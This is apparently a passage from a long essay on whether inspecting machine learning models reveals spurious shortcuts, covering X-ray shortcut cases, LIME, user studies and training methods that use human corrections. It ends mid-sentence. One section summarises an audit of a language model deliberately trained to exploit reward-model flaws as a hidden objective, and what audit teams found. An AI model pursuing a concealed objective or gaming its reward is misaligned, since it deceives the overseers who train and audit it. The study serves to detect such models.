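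Heat maps played a smaller part in this case. Zech and colleagues made them for a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital, and the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. This shows that the token can identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

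The networks could also identify which Mount Sinai department had taken an image. Zech and colleagues learned afterwards that the emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines and stored its images with light and dark reversed. They noticed this by looking at the X-rays, without using any explanation of the model.

Testing a model at an outside hospital may not reveal a flaw that comes from a practice all hospitals share. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and might then do well on records from any hospital but miss untreated patients in an emergency department. As with asthma, the problem would come from using records of treated patients to make decisions about untreated ones.

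DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined several kinds of evidence in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), they suspected a problem before reading any explanation. Many published models had learned from COVID-19 images from one source and healthy or other images from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the disease perfectly.

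DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way and tested them on X-rays from Spain, where the models lost half their predictive performance. They then trained models on the Spanish images, which all came from one region and which they had expected to be safer. These models showed a similar drop when tested on the original set of images.

DeGrave and colleagues then turned to explanations of the model. Heat maps often highlighted left-right markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges. Another method used neural networks to alter a COVID-negative image until it resembled a positive one, often adding or removing markers in the process. To test whether the markers affected the model's predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, far more than swapping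 random patches of the same size did.

Some heat maps also highlighted the lungs, so a radiologist who saw only those maps might have been reassured. The outside test gave DeGrave and colleagues a reason to keep looking. But they warn that outside tests are not enough, because some shortcuts work in several hospitals. Their models also relied on how patients were positioned, and that cue also worked on the Spanish data.

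### Knee X-rays and beer

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 would be chance. Because the task should have been impossible, these results were enough to show that something was wrong, without an explanation of the model or a test at an outside hospital.

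Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the models' predictions of beer drinking to cues such as differences between X-ray machines and clinics. Removing these cues helped only a little because the models used other cues instead.

Some of the cues in the experiment may not have been accidents of data collection. Knee X-rays probably contain some information about a patient's sex, age and weight, all of which may be related to diet. A model that guessed beer drinking from these traits would be using a real but indirect pattern. Developers can still use the same kind of test as a simple check. If a model can predict something absurd from a set of images, a good score on a plausible medical question is weak evidence that it has found signs of disease.

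### Models trained without labels

The models described so far learned from examples with known answers. Many newer systems are built on a model that first learns from unlabelled data, for instance by working out which pictures resemble each other. Developers then adapt that model to many tasks, so a fault in it can spread to all of them.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) examined unsupervised models using explanations related to the heat maps that exposed the horse classifier, and found that reliance on irrelevant cues was widespread. Explanations are especially useful for these models because developers may not yet have a task on which to test them.

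"Widespread" applies only to the models that Kauffmann and colleagues examined. Estimating how common the problem is in general would require applying the same procedure to a random sample of models.

### The tank detector

A much older story about a spurious cue is probably untrue. In the version quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, researchers trained a neural network to recognise tanks partly hidden among trees. It worked on their photographs but failed on new ones from the same woods. Someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one.

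The details vary between tellings. In a version collected by the AI Incident Database (2011), the two rolls of film had been developed differently. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces many versions and concludes that the incident probably did not happen.

The story may have grown out of a remark by Ed Fredkin, an early computer scientist. In an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalled attending a talk about a network that detected tanks and pointing out that the weather differed between the two pictures. If that is the source, people who later retold the story turned Fredkin's suggestion of a possible flaw into a discovery.

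Even if the story were true, it would not be evidence that reading a model helps people find flaws. In the story, the model fails on new photographs, and someone works out why by looking at the pictures.

### What case reports cannot show

Caruana (2017) concluded in a set of slides that an expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it. To support that as a general rule, we would need to know how reliable inspection is, and we can't learn that from case reports.

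The most obvious gap in these reports is the number of faults that readers miss. Ten published discoveries could come from inspecting 12 faulty models or 1,000, and the reports would look the same. We know about the blue strips in the aeroplane pictures and the chest pain pattern in the pneumonia data only because someone looked again with a better method.

False alarms are also hard to count, because a researcher who suspects a cue and then finds that it is genuine has little to publish. Some suspicions are never investigated, and an expert may delete a pattern without learning whether it was real. Case reports therefore cannot show whether experts are selective enough to do more good than harm.

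It is also unclear whether these discoveries prevented any harm. The pneumonia network was never used on patients, and doctors who already knew to send people with asthma to intensive care might have ignored its advice. DeGrave said in Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* that the COVID-19 models were probably used rarely or never in clinical care. At least one had been installed in several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it for treatment or only for research.

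The pneumonia researchers' caution may also have harmed some patients, because the network they gave up was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on one of their datasets. A less accurate model may send home more patients who need hospital care. Nobody measured whether avoiding the network's hidden faults helped patients more than the replacement model's mistakes hurt them.

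## Controlled experiments: can people find a model's flaws?

Case reports leave out the flaws that nobody noticed. Experimenters can measure how often people miss a flaw by planting one in a model and recording how many people find it. They also need to show people a sound model, because someone who distrusts every model would otherwise seem good at finding flaws.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009), an early experiment, gives the argument from correction some support. It studied topic models, which identify themes in a collection of documents and represent each theme as a list of its most typical words. The researchers added a word from elsewhere to each list and asked people to pick it out. Finding "carburettor" among "violin", "cello", "flute" and "oboe" is easy, but if the original words have no clear theme, people can only guess. Models that were better at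 predicting held-out documents often had themes that people found less meaningful. People were therefore judging something that the held-out score did not measure, although a muddled theme isn't necessarily a flaw in a model used for prediction.

### How LIME explains a prediction

The best-known evidence that explanations expose flaws comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, because it only needs to run the model and record the outputs. It explains one prediction at a time:

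1. Divide the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces removed or greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Choose a small number of pieces, K, and fit a linear model that predicts the complex model's outputs from which of those pieces are present.
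6. Show the user the K pieces and their weights in the linear model.

The linear model g is the one that makes this sum as small as possible without using more than K pieces:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the complex model's output for it, and g(z) is the linear model's. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

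Suppose a classifier decides whether a message comes from a discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity, and only two words in the message matter. The figures are invented.

| Words left in the message | Model's probability of "atheism" |
|---|---|
| "Posting" and "God" | 0.90 |
| "Posting" | 0.85 |
| "God" | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.25 |

The linear model fitted to these outputs gives "Posting" a weight of 0.60 and "God" a weight of 0.05. A reader can see that the classifier relies almost entirely on a word unrelated to religion.

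LIME can miss a cue that doesn't correspond to any of the pieces it divides an input into. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The colour covers the whole picture, so no patch accounts for the label. LIME's linear model may also fit badly if the complex model behaves irregularly even on close copies of the input.

### Choosing between two classifiers

The "Posting" problem was real. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on a standard collection of messages in which "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were about atheism. They trained a second classifier after removing many of the words they expected not to generalise, then tested both on religious and atheist websites to see which was better in practice.

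| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the held-out score would have picked the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them both classifiers' explanations of six messages side by side, with six words per message. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They were good at choosing the classifier that did better on the websites, especially when a program selected a varied set of messages.

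Many researchers had published classifiers with this flaw without noticing it. In an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and still missed the problem. The workers' task was easier than most real audits, though, because they had two classifiers to compare and knew they had to choose one. A hospital usually has one model and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. "Posting" also stands out in a list of reasons for calling a message atheist.

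### Huskies, wolves and snow

In their other well-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The resulting classifier classified an animal as a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. It got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

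| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half of the students suspected the snow before they saw an explanation, so the pictures alone gave a strong hint. Some others might have noticed it on a second look even without explanations, and there was no control group to test this. Still, the increase from 12 students to 25 is large, and a second look is unlikely to account for all of it. The experiment doesn't show whether the students would also have lost trust in a sound classifier, because they never saw one.

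### An apartment with too many bathrooms

People should notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can read the model directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments to test this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always made the same prediction.

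The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, and the prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the weights had all the information they needed to work this out, but in the first experiment they corrected the prediction less than participants who saw only the predicted price. The same happened in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels.

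Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights did worse again, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who got it.

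People who saw the weights of the two-input model were, however, best at predicting the model's output. This may even have contributed to the problem. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's output before giving their own estimate, so those who guessed accurately started from a number that was too high.

Reading the model made people less likely to catch its largest errors, even though it was about as simple as a model can be. The participants were laypeople, and an estate agent would probably have noticed the bathrooms.

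### Data scientists and faulty data

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues added common problems to a dataset about Americans' incomes in 1994, trained models on it, and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company investigate the models. Six used a generalized additive model, and five used SHAP with a more complex model. The researchers asked them about each problem area in turn and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

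| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| A tenth of high earners had their age replaced with 38 | 4 |
| The same employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two inputs recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data might not work today | 10 |
| A few misclassified cases were too little to base improvements on | 8 |

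A data scientist could raise the last two problems from general knowledge, without looking at a chart. The first four were faults in the data that the charts could help reveal, and participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44.

The altered ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the model's age curve. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

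In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the labels on some charts so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were paying at least some attention to the content. But few of them said they were suspicious, and they were about as willing to deploy the model as people who saw the correct charts. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready for deployment.

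Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less effort. This favours interpretable models over post-hoc explanations, although most people misunderstood parts of both. Data scientists using these tools missed most of the faults, but neither study had a group that worked without an interpretability tool, so the studies can't show whether the tools helped a little or made things worse.

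### Spurious cues that nobody mentioned

Heat maps can highlight a spurious cue and still fail to convince people that the model is bad. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network got 97% right on backgrounds with no animal in them, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. Most heat-map methods they tried clearly highlighted the background.

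They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling programs that recognise dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with two of the heat-map methods and 3 with the third. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers said the heat maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The heat maps would have helped little in finding those labels, since they looked much the same whether a training picture was labelled correctly or not.

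A real auditor usually doesn't know which cue to look for, as the researchers in these studies do. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore told some participants about possible spurious cues and left others to find them. The cues were a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The researchers classed a model as flawed if adding a cue to new pictures moved more than 85% of its predictions to the class associated with that cue. In a sound model, the figure was below 10% for every cue.

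The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, saw either a heat map, a list of the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, results from a method called TCAV, or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept, which the user must first define by collecting examples, such as pictures with tags. The table gives participants' median ratings of whether to deploy the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

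| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been told about the cues and used TCAV rejected the flawed model. Participants who did not know about the cues rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one if they had heat maps or TCAV, and rated the two the same if they had no explanation. But a rating of 3 is noncommittal, and a company that received it would probably go ahead with the model.

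Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely heat maps matched a picture highlighting only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For dog photographs, the simplest heat-map method scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. Other methods also highlighted the tag in both cases. A reviewer who saw the highlighted tag could therefore reject a sound model. The heat maps did better on hand X-rays, where scores were clearly higher for flawed models, but scores for sound models were still about 0.5. TCAV was less prone to such false alarms.

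None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. A heat map can highlight a tag in one corner, but it can't show that the model relied on sharpness. Whether people find a flaw also depends on which pictures they inspect, since someone who looks only at X-rays without the tag won't see it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting spurious cues even when nobody knows the cue beforehand. But its method evaluates the explanations themselves, and an explanation could contain enough information to distinguish a flawed model from a sound one without a person being able to see the difference.

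### Clinicians and models that predicted age

The most direct test of domain experts is a randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023, which the University of Michigan describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

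Each clinician began with two cases without AI, and average accuracy on these was 73.0%. The clinicians then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps, in points (95% interval) | Change with heat maps |
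|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have had no effect, or they may have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased models. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

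The heat maps also seem to have helped about as much with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased ones. If clinicians had used them to detect bias, the maps should have helped mainly with the biased models.

One biased model had learned to predict age, and its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. To avoid being misled, a clinician had to notice that the highlighting was in the wrong place, infer that the model was unreliable, and disregard its prediction. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A clinician who has seen many untidy heat maps might reasonably assume that this was another one.

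The radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues also accepted many wrong diagnoses, but GPT-4's errors there followed no planted pattern. In the Michigan study, the errors had a single cause that appeared in the explanations. But each clinician saw only three biased predictions among mostly sound ones, and nobody told them that a model might be biased. A doctor who used such a model for months might notice that it diagnoses pneumonia in nearly every old patient.

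Heat maps added little to accuracy in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as having a low risk of bias. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% changed for the worse. Clinicians in other studies in the review rated heat maps as trustworthy and easy to understand.

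These results are a problem for the American exemption for software whose advice clinicians can independently review, because clinicians who are given an explanation may still miss errors in the advice.

### A hidden objective in a language model

Flaws are harder to find in a language model because it can do so many things. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and search its training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

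The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the language model's internal activity into a long list of candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can look for entries that become active in suspicious places and read the texts that activate them. Lee and colleagues warn that the concepts depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. They also note that changing one entry can affect several behaviours, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. These limitations matter less to an auditor who only wants a lead than to one who wants proof.

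The audit doesn't show how much the autoencoders added. The team that failed had neither the training data nor the model's internals. Access to the data might explain the whole difference. A fair test would compare teams that have the data but no interpretability tools with teams that have both. The audit also involved only one model and four teams, so differences in the investigators' skill could have mattered a great deal.

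### Automated searches for spurious cues

If people struggle to think of the right cue, a program could suggest some. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that does this for text classifiers. One test used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, such as the presence of a certain word. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
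2. The system runs this code on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It checks whether the classifier tends to give that label even to texts that have the pattern but a different correct label.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the label falls, the system concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

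The last two steps are needed because a pattern in the data may have no effect on the classifier. For example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times higher when the word "never" is present, but that doesn't show that a particular classifier uses the word. The system confirmed that BERT, a widely used language network, relied on nine of ten candidate patterns, and that RoBERTa, a related network, relied on only six. In a test on classifiers that judge whether reviews are positive or negative, the system confirmed none, which is some evidence that it doesn't raise false alarms everywhere.

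The patterns it found for inference included negation and words shared by the two sentences, which are the best-known ones. Researchers have written about these since 2018, so the language model that proposed them was probably trained on text about them. Finding an unpublished pattern would be stronger evidence.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares heat maps from three image networks. The first is the model under audit, the second learns the same task from data balanced for a sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex, and the third learns to predict that attribute. If the audited model and the attribute model highlight the same regions, and the balanced model doesn't account for the overlap, the audited model may be using the attribute as a shortcut. The method then groups images with similar patterns,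 much as Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heat maps to find the blue strips in aeroplane pictures. Some groups have much higher error rates than others, so an auditor can start with those.

This saves the auditor from looking through thousands of heat maps, but someone still has to name the attribute before the search begins. The search would have found the blue strips only if the auditor had already thought of padding.

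In both systems, a person still has to decide whether a cue is spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava formally define a spurious correlation as any attribute associated with a label, which would include every useful clue. Their language model proposes only patterns that seem unnecessary for the task, but even the word "never" is sometimes what makes two sentences contradict each other. For the pneumonia data, an automated search could have discovered that asthma lowered the predicted risk and confirmed that the model used it, but it would have taken someone who knew about intensive care to see why that was dangerous.

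### Who looks, and what they already suspect

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their strange apartments by reading the model. They could easily see from its weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that a black box would have made this harder. The participants saw the same weights and missed the problem. The researchers were looking for a way to make the model fail and had time to think about it, while the participants were trying to price an apartment for a payment of $1 to $2.50. Clinicians in the Michigan study likewise had a patient to diagnose. Reading a model may therefore work much better as a separate job before anyone uses the model than as part of a doctor's consultation.

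Experience helps somewhat. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Knowledge of the subject can matter more when the explanation is in familiar terms, as with the workers who recognised that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. The argument from correction describes experts who have a model from their own field, plenty of time and the specific task of finding its faults. None of these experiments tested that situation, so they may underestimate what such experts could do.

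*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which people classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI. They adopted less of its bias when warned that it could be wrong. Warnings can also make people doubt good models. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV users who knew about possible spurious cues gave both the sound model and the flawed model median ratings one point lower than those who did not. They were more suspicious of both models but no better at telling them apart. Among people with heat maps, the median ratings were the same with or without the warning.

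Someone who suspects that a model relies on a specific cue can test for that directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm that their models were flawed. Explanations would therefore be most useful for suggesting cues that nobody had thought of. Lists of words have suggested such cues to people with no training in machine learning, but heat maps have a much weaker record of doing so.

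## Methods for training a model on human corrections

A person who finds that a model relies on a spurious cue must then express the correction in a form that training can use. The main options are to penalise the model for using the cue, add training examples in which the cue varies at random, edit the model by hand, or delete a named concept from it.

### The correction loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, described a loop in which a person can correct a model's reasons as well as its answers:

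1. The program picks an example that it expects to be informative.
2. The model predicts a label, and an explanation method such as LIME lists the parts of the example that contributed to the prediction.
3. The person checks both. If the label is wrong, they supply the right one. If the label is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, they mark the irrelevant part.
4. The program converts the marks into new training data, or into a change in what training rewards, and trains the model again.
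5. The loop repeats until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

Active learning also picks examples and retrains the model, but the person only supplies labels, which cannot indicate that the model got the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a scan from hospital A has the scanner tag and also shows the shadow on the lung, and the patient has the disease. A model that relies on the tag and one that relies on the shadow both get this case right, so training on the label does not favor either.

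Only a scan on which the tag and the shadow indicate different diagnoses can distinguish the two models. Active learning might select such a scan, but it usually selects cases where the model is uncertain, and a model that relies on the tag can be confident even when the tag is wrong. If the tag matched the diagnosis on every scan from hospital A, no label from that hospital could expose the problem.

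Teso and Kersting also argue that people who only supply labels have little basis for trusting the trained model, because they mostly see cases where its predictions are uncertain and never see how it decides. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tested part of this claim with 106 people, who watched a simulated model learn to classify small black-and-white images, with its accuracy rising from 50% to 100%. Some participants saw only the model's answers, while others also saw explanations that came to show either the correct rule or a wrong one. Wrong explanations lowered trust even when the answers were right. Participants knew the correct rule from the start, which may not be true of a doctor reading a heat map.

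Explanations can also mislead the person giving corrections. Early in training, a model's explanations may be arbitrarily bad and draw attention to irrelevant details, so Teso and Kersting suggest hiding them for the first few rounds.

### Penalising reliance on marked inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published a way to train on marked inputs in 2017, and Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes it in detail. Training normally looks for the model with the smallest error. Here it looks for the model with the smallest value of

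Σₙ errorₙ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × gₙ_d)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The error for example n is −log of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Aₙ_d is 1 if a person marked input d as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The gradient gₙ_d is the rate at which the sum of the log probabilities of all possible answers changes as input d changes, so it measures how sensitive the model is to that input. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

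Suppose the model for hospital A has two inputs, the tag and the shadow, each equal to +1 if present and −1 if absent. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to get z, and converts z into a probability of disease, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient at the tag is (1 − 2p) × w, where w is the tag's weight. The table compares a model that gives the tag a weight of 2 and the shadow none with a model that does the reverse. As before, the tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases and the shadow in 85%. An expert has marked the tag as irrelevant on every scan.

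| Model relies on | Average error | Average squared gradient at the tag | Total if λ₁ = 0 | Total if λ₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.23 | 2.32 | 0.23 | 2.55 |
| Shadow | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The totals omit the last term, which is the same for both models. Without the penalty, the model that uses the tag has the lower total, but when λ₁ is above about 0.09, the model that uses the shadow does.

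Developers can't choose λ₁ in the usual way, by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data, because those data contain the same cue and the model scores best on them with no penalty. Ross recommends raising λ₁ until the error and the penalty are about the same size, and found that being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. If λ₁ is far too high, the penalty outweighs the error and the model does no better than guessing.

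Ross tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. With the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network achieved on digits without squares.

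In another experiment, Ross used small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule. Getting them to learn the top-row rule instead required marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some marked images. When the marks ruled out everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

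Ross also proposed a version for when nobody knows which inputs to mark. The program trains a model, marks the inputs that model relied on most, and trains another that must rely on other inputs. After several rounds, an expert can choose among models that are about equally accurate but rely on different inputs. On the digits, the second model no longer depended on the squares, but some later ones did again, so the expert still has to recognise which models ignore the squares.

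### Adding examples in which the cue is random

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, changes the training data instead. For each part of an example that the person marks as irrelevant, the program makes several copies of the example with that part changed and the label kept the same. If the person marks a tag on a scan, for example, the program might add the tag to some copies and paint it out of others.

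Suppose an expert marks the tag on every scan from hospital A, and the program makes c copies of each scan with the tag present or absent at random. The tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of the originals and 50% of the copies, so across all the training data it matches in

(95 + 50c)/(1 + c) percent

of cases. This is 72.5% with one copy per scan and 57.5% with five. The shadow still matches in 85% of cases, so even one copy makes it the better cue.

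Schramowski and colleagues found a similar pattern with pictures of clothing that had misleading patches in the corners. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per correction, and 85% with three or five. Training with Ross's penalty also gave 85%.

Training on altered copies works with any kind of model, whereas the penalty requires a model with computable gradients. But someone has to decide how to alter the marked part. Teso and Kersting suggest, among other options, replacing it with the corresponding part of another example from the same class. That would work poorly for the tag, because most other scans of patients with the disease also have it.

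Keeping the label also assumes that the marked part is irrelevant. If an expert marks the shadow by mistake, the program will erase it from scans of sick patients and still label those scans as diseased.

### Correcting a model of plant disease

Schramowski and colleagues applied a version of Ross's penalty to a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves. They used colour photographs and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light. A network trained on the hyperspectral images scored 99%, which seemed too high for such a difficult task.

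Heat maps showed that the network recognised diseased samples by the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar reflected light differently under healthy and infected leaves. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf and retrained the network.

They had no images without the agar cue, so they tested the hyperspectral network by replacing the background of each test image with an average colour. One test used the average of the background regions, and the other used the average of whole images. The scores give equal weight to healthy and diseased leaves.

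| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered the score by 4 points where the cue held and raised it by 6 or 32 points where the cue failed, depending on the replacement. By the rule for removing a suspect cue, the correction was worthwhile if the chance of failure was above 40% for the replacement that gained 6 points, or above 11% for the one that gained 32. A field of sugar beet would contain no agar, so the chance of failure there is close to 100%.

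Other corrections in the study were less clearly successful. With the colour photographs, the researchers could not make the network fully ignore the background at any setting they tried. After they corrected a network that recognised horses by the photographer's tag, its heat maps stopped highlighting the tag, but its accuracy across five kinds of object fell from 78% to 73%. They reported no score on pictures with the tags removed, so the benefit is unknown.

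### Corrections that hide a cue

After the correction, the heat maps for the hyperspectral network highlighted only the leaf, but its accuracy still fell from 95% to 87% or 82% when the background changed. The drop may have occurred because the new backgrounds were artificial, but the network may also have kept using the agar in a way the heat maps no longer showed.

That can happen because the penalty acts on an explanation, and a model can satisfy it while still using the cue. In the hospital example, the tag input is always −1 or +1. A flexible network's output could be flat around each of those values and climb steeply between them. The gradient with respect to the tag input would then be zero on every training scan, and so would the penalty, but adding or removing a tag would still change the diagnosis. The simple model in the worked example couldn't do this because its output has no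 flat stretches.

Schramowski and colleagues applied their penalty to a late layer of the network, which creates another possible way for the network to keep using the background. Each position in such a layer combines information from a wide area of the image, so a position over the leaf could carry information about the nearby agar. The heat map would then attribute that information to the leaf.

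Training on altered copies is less prone to this problem because it changes the cue itself and requires the model to give the same answer. Whatever the method, the safest check is one that was not used in training. A clean heat map is weak evidence that a model ignores a tag if the model was trained to produce one, so developers who penalise a gradient should then paint out the tag and see whether the prediction changes.

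### Redrawing the curves of an additive model

In a generalized additive model, an expert can directly change the effect of an input. Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility requires that a person can predict how changing an input will change the output and can reliably modify that response. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes a physician using GAM Changer to make such changes to a model that predicts whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis. The model was trained on the records of 26,564 patients at a large hospital.

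The physician edited the curve for body temperature in three places:

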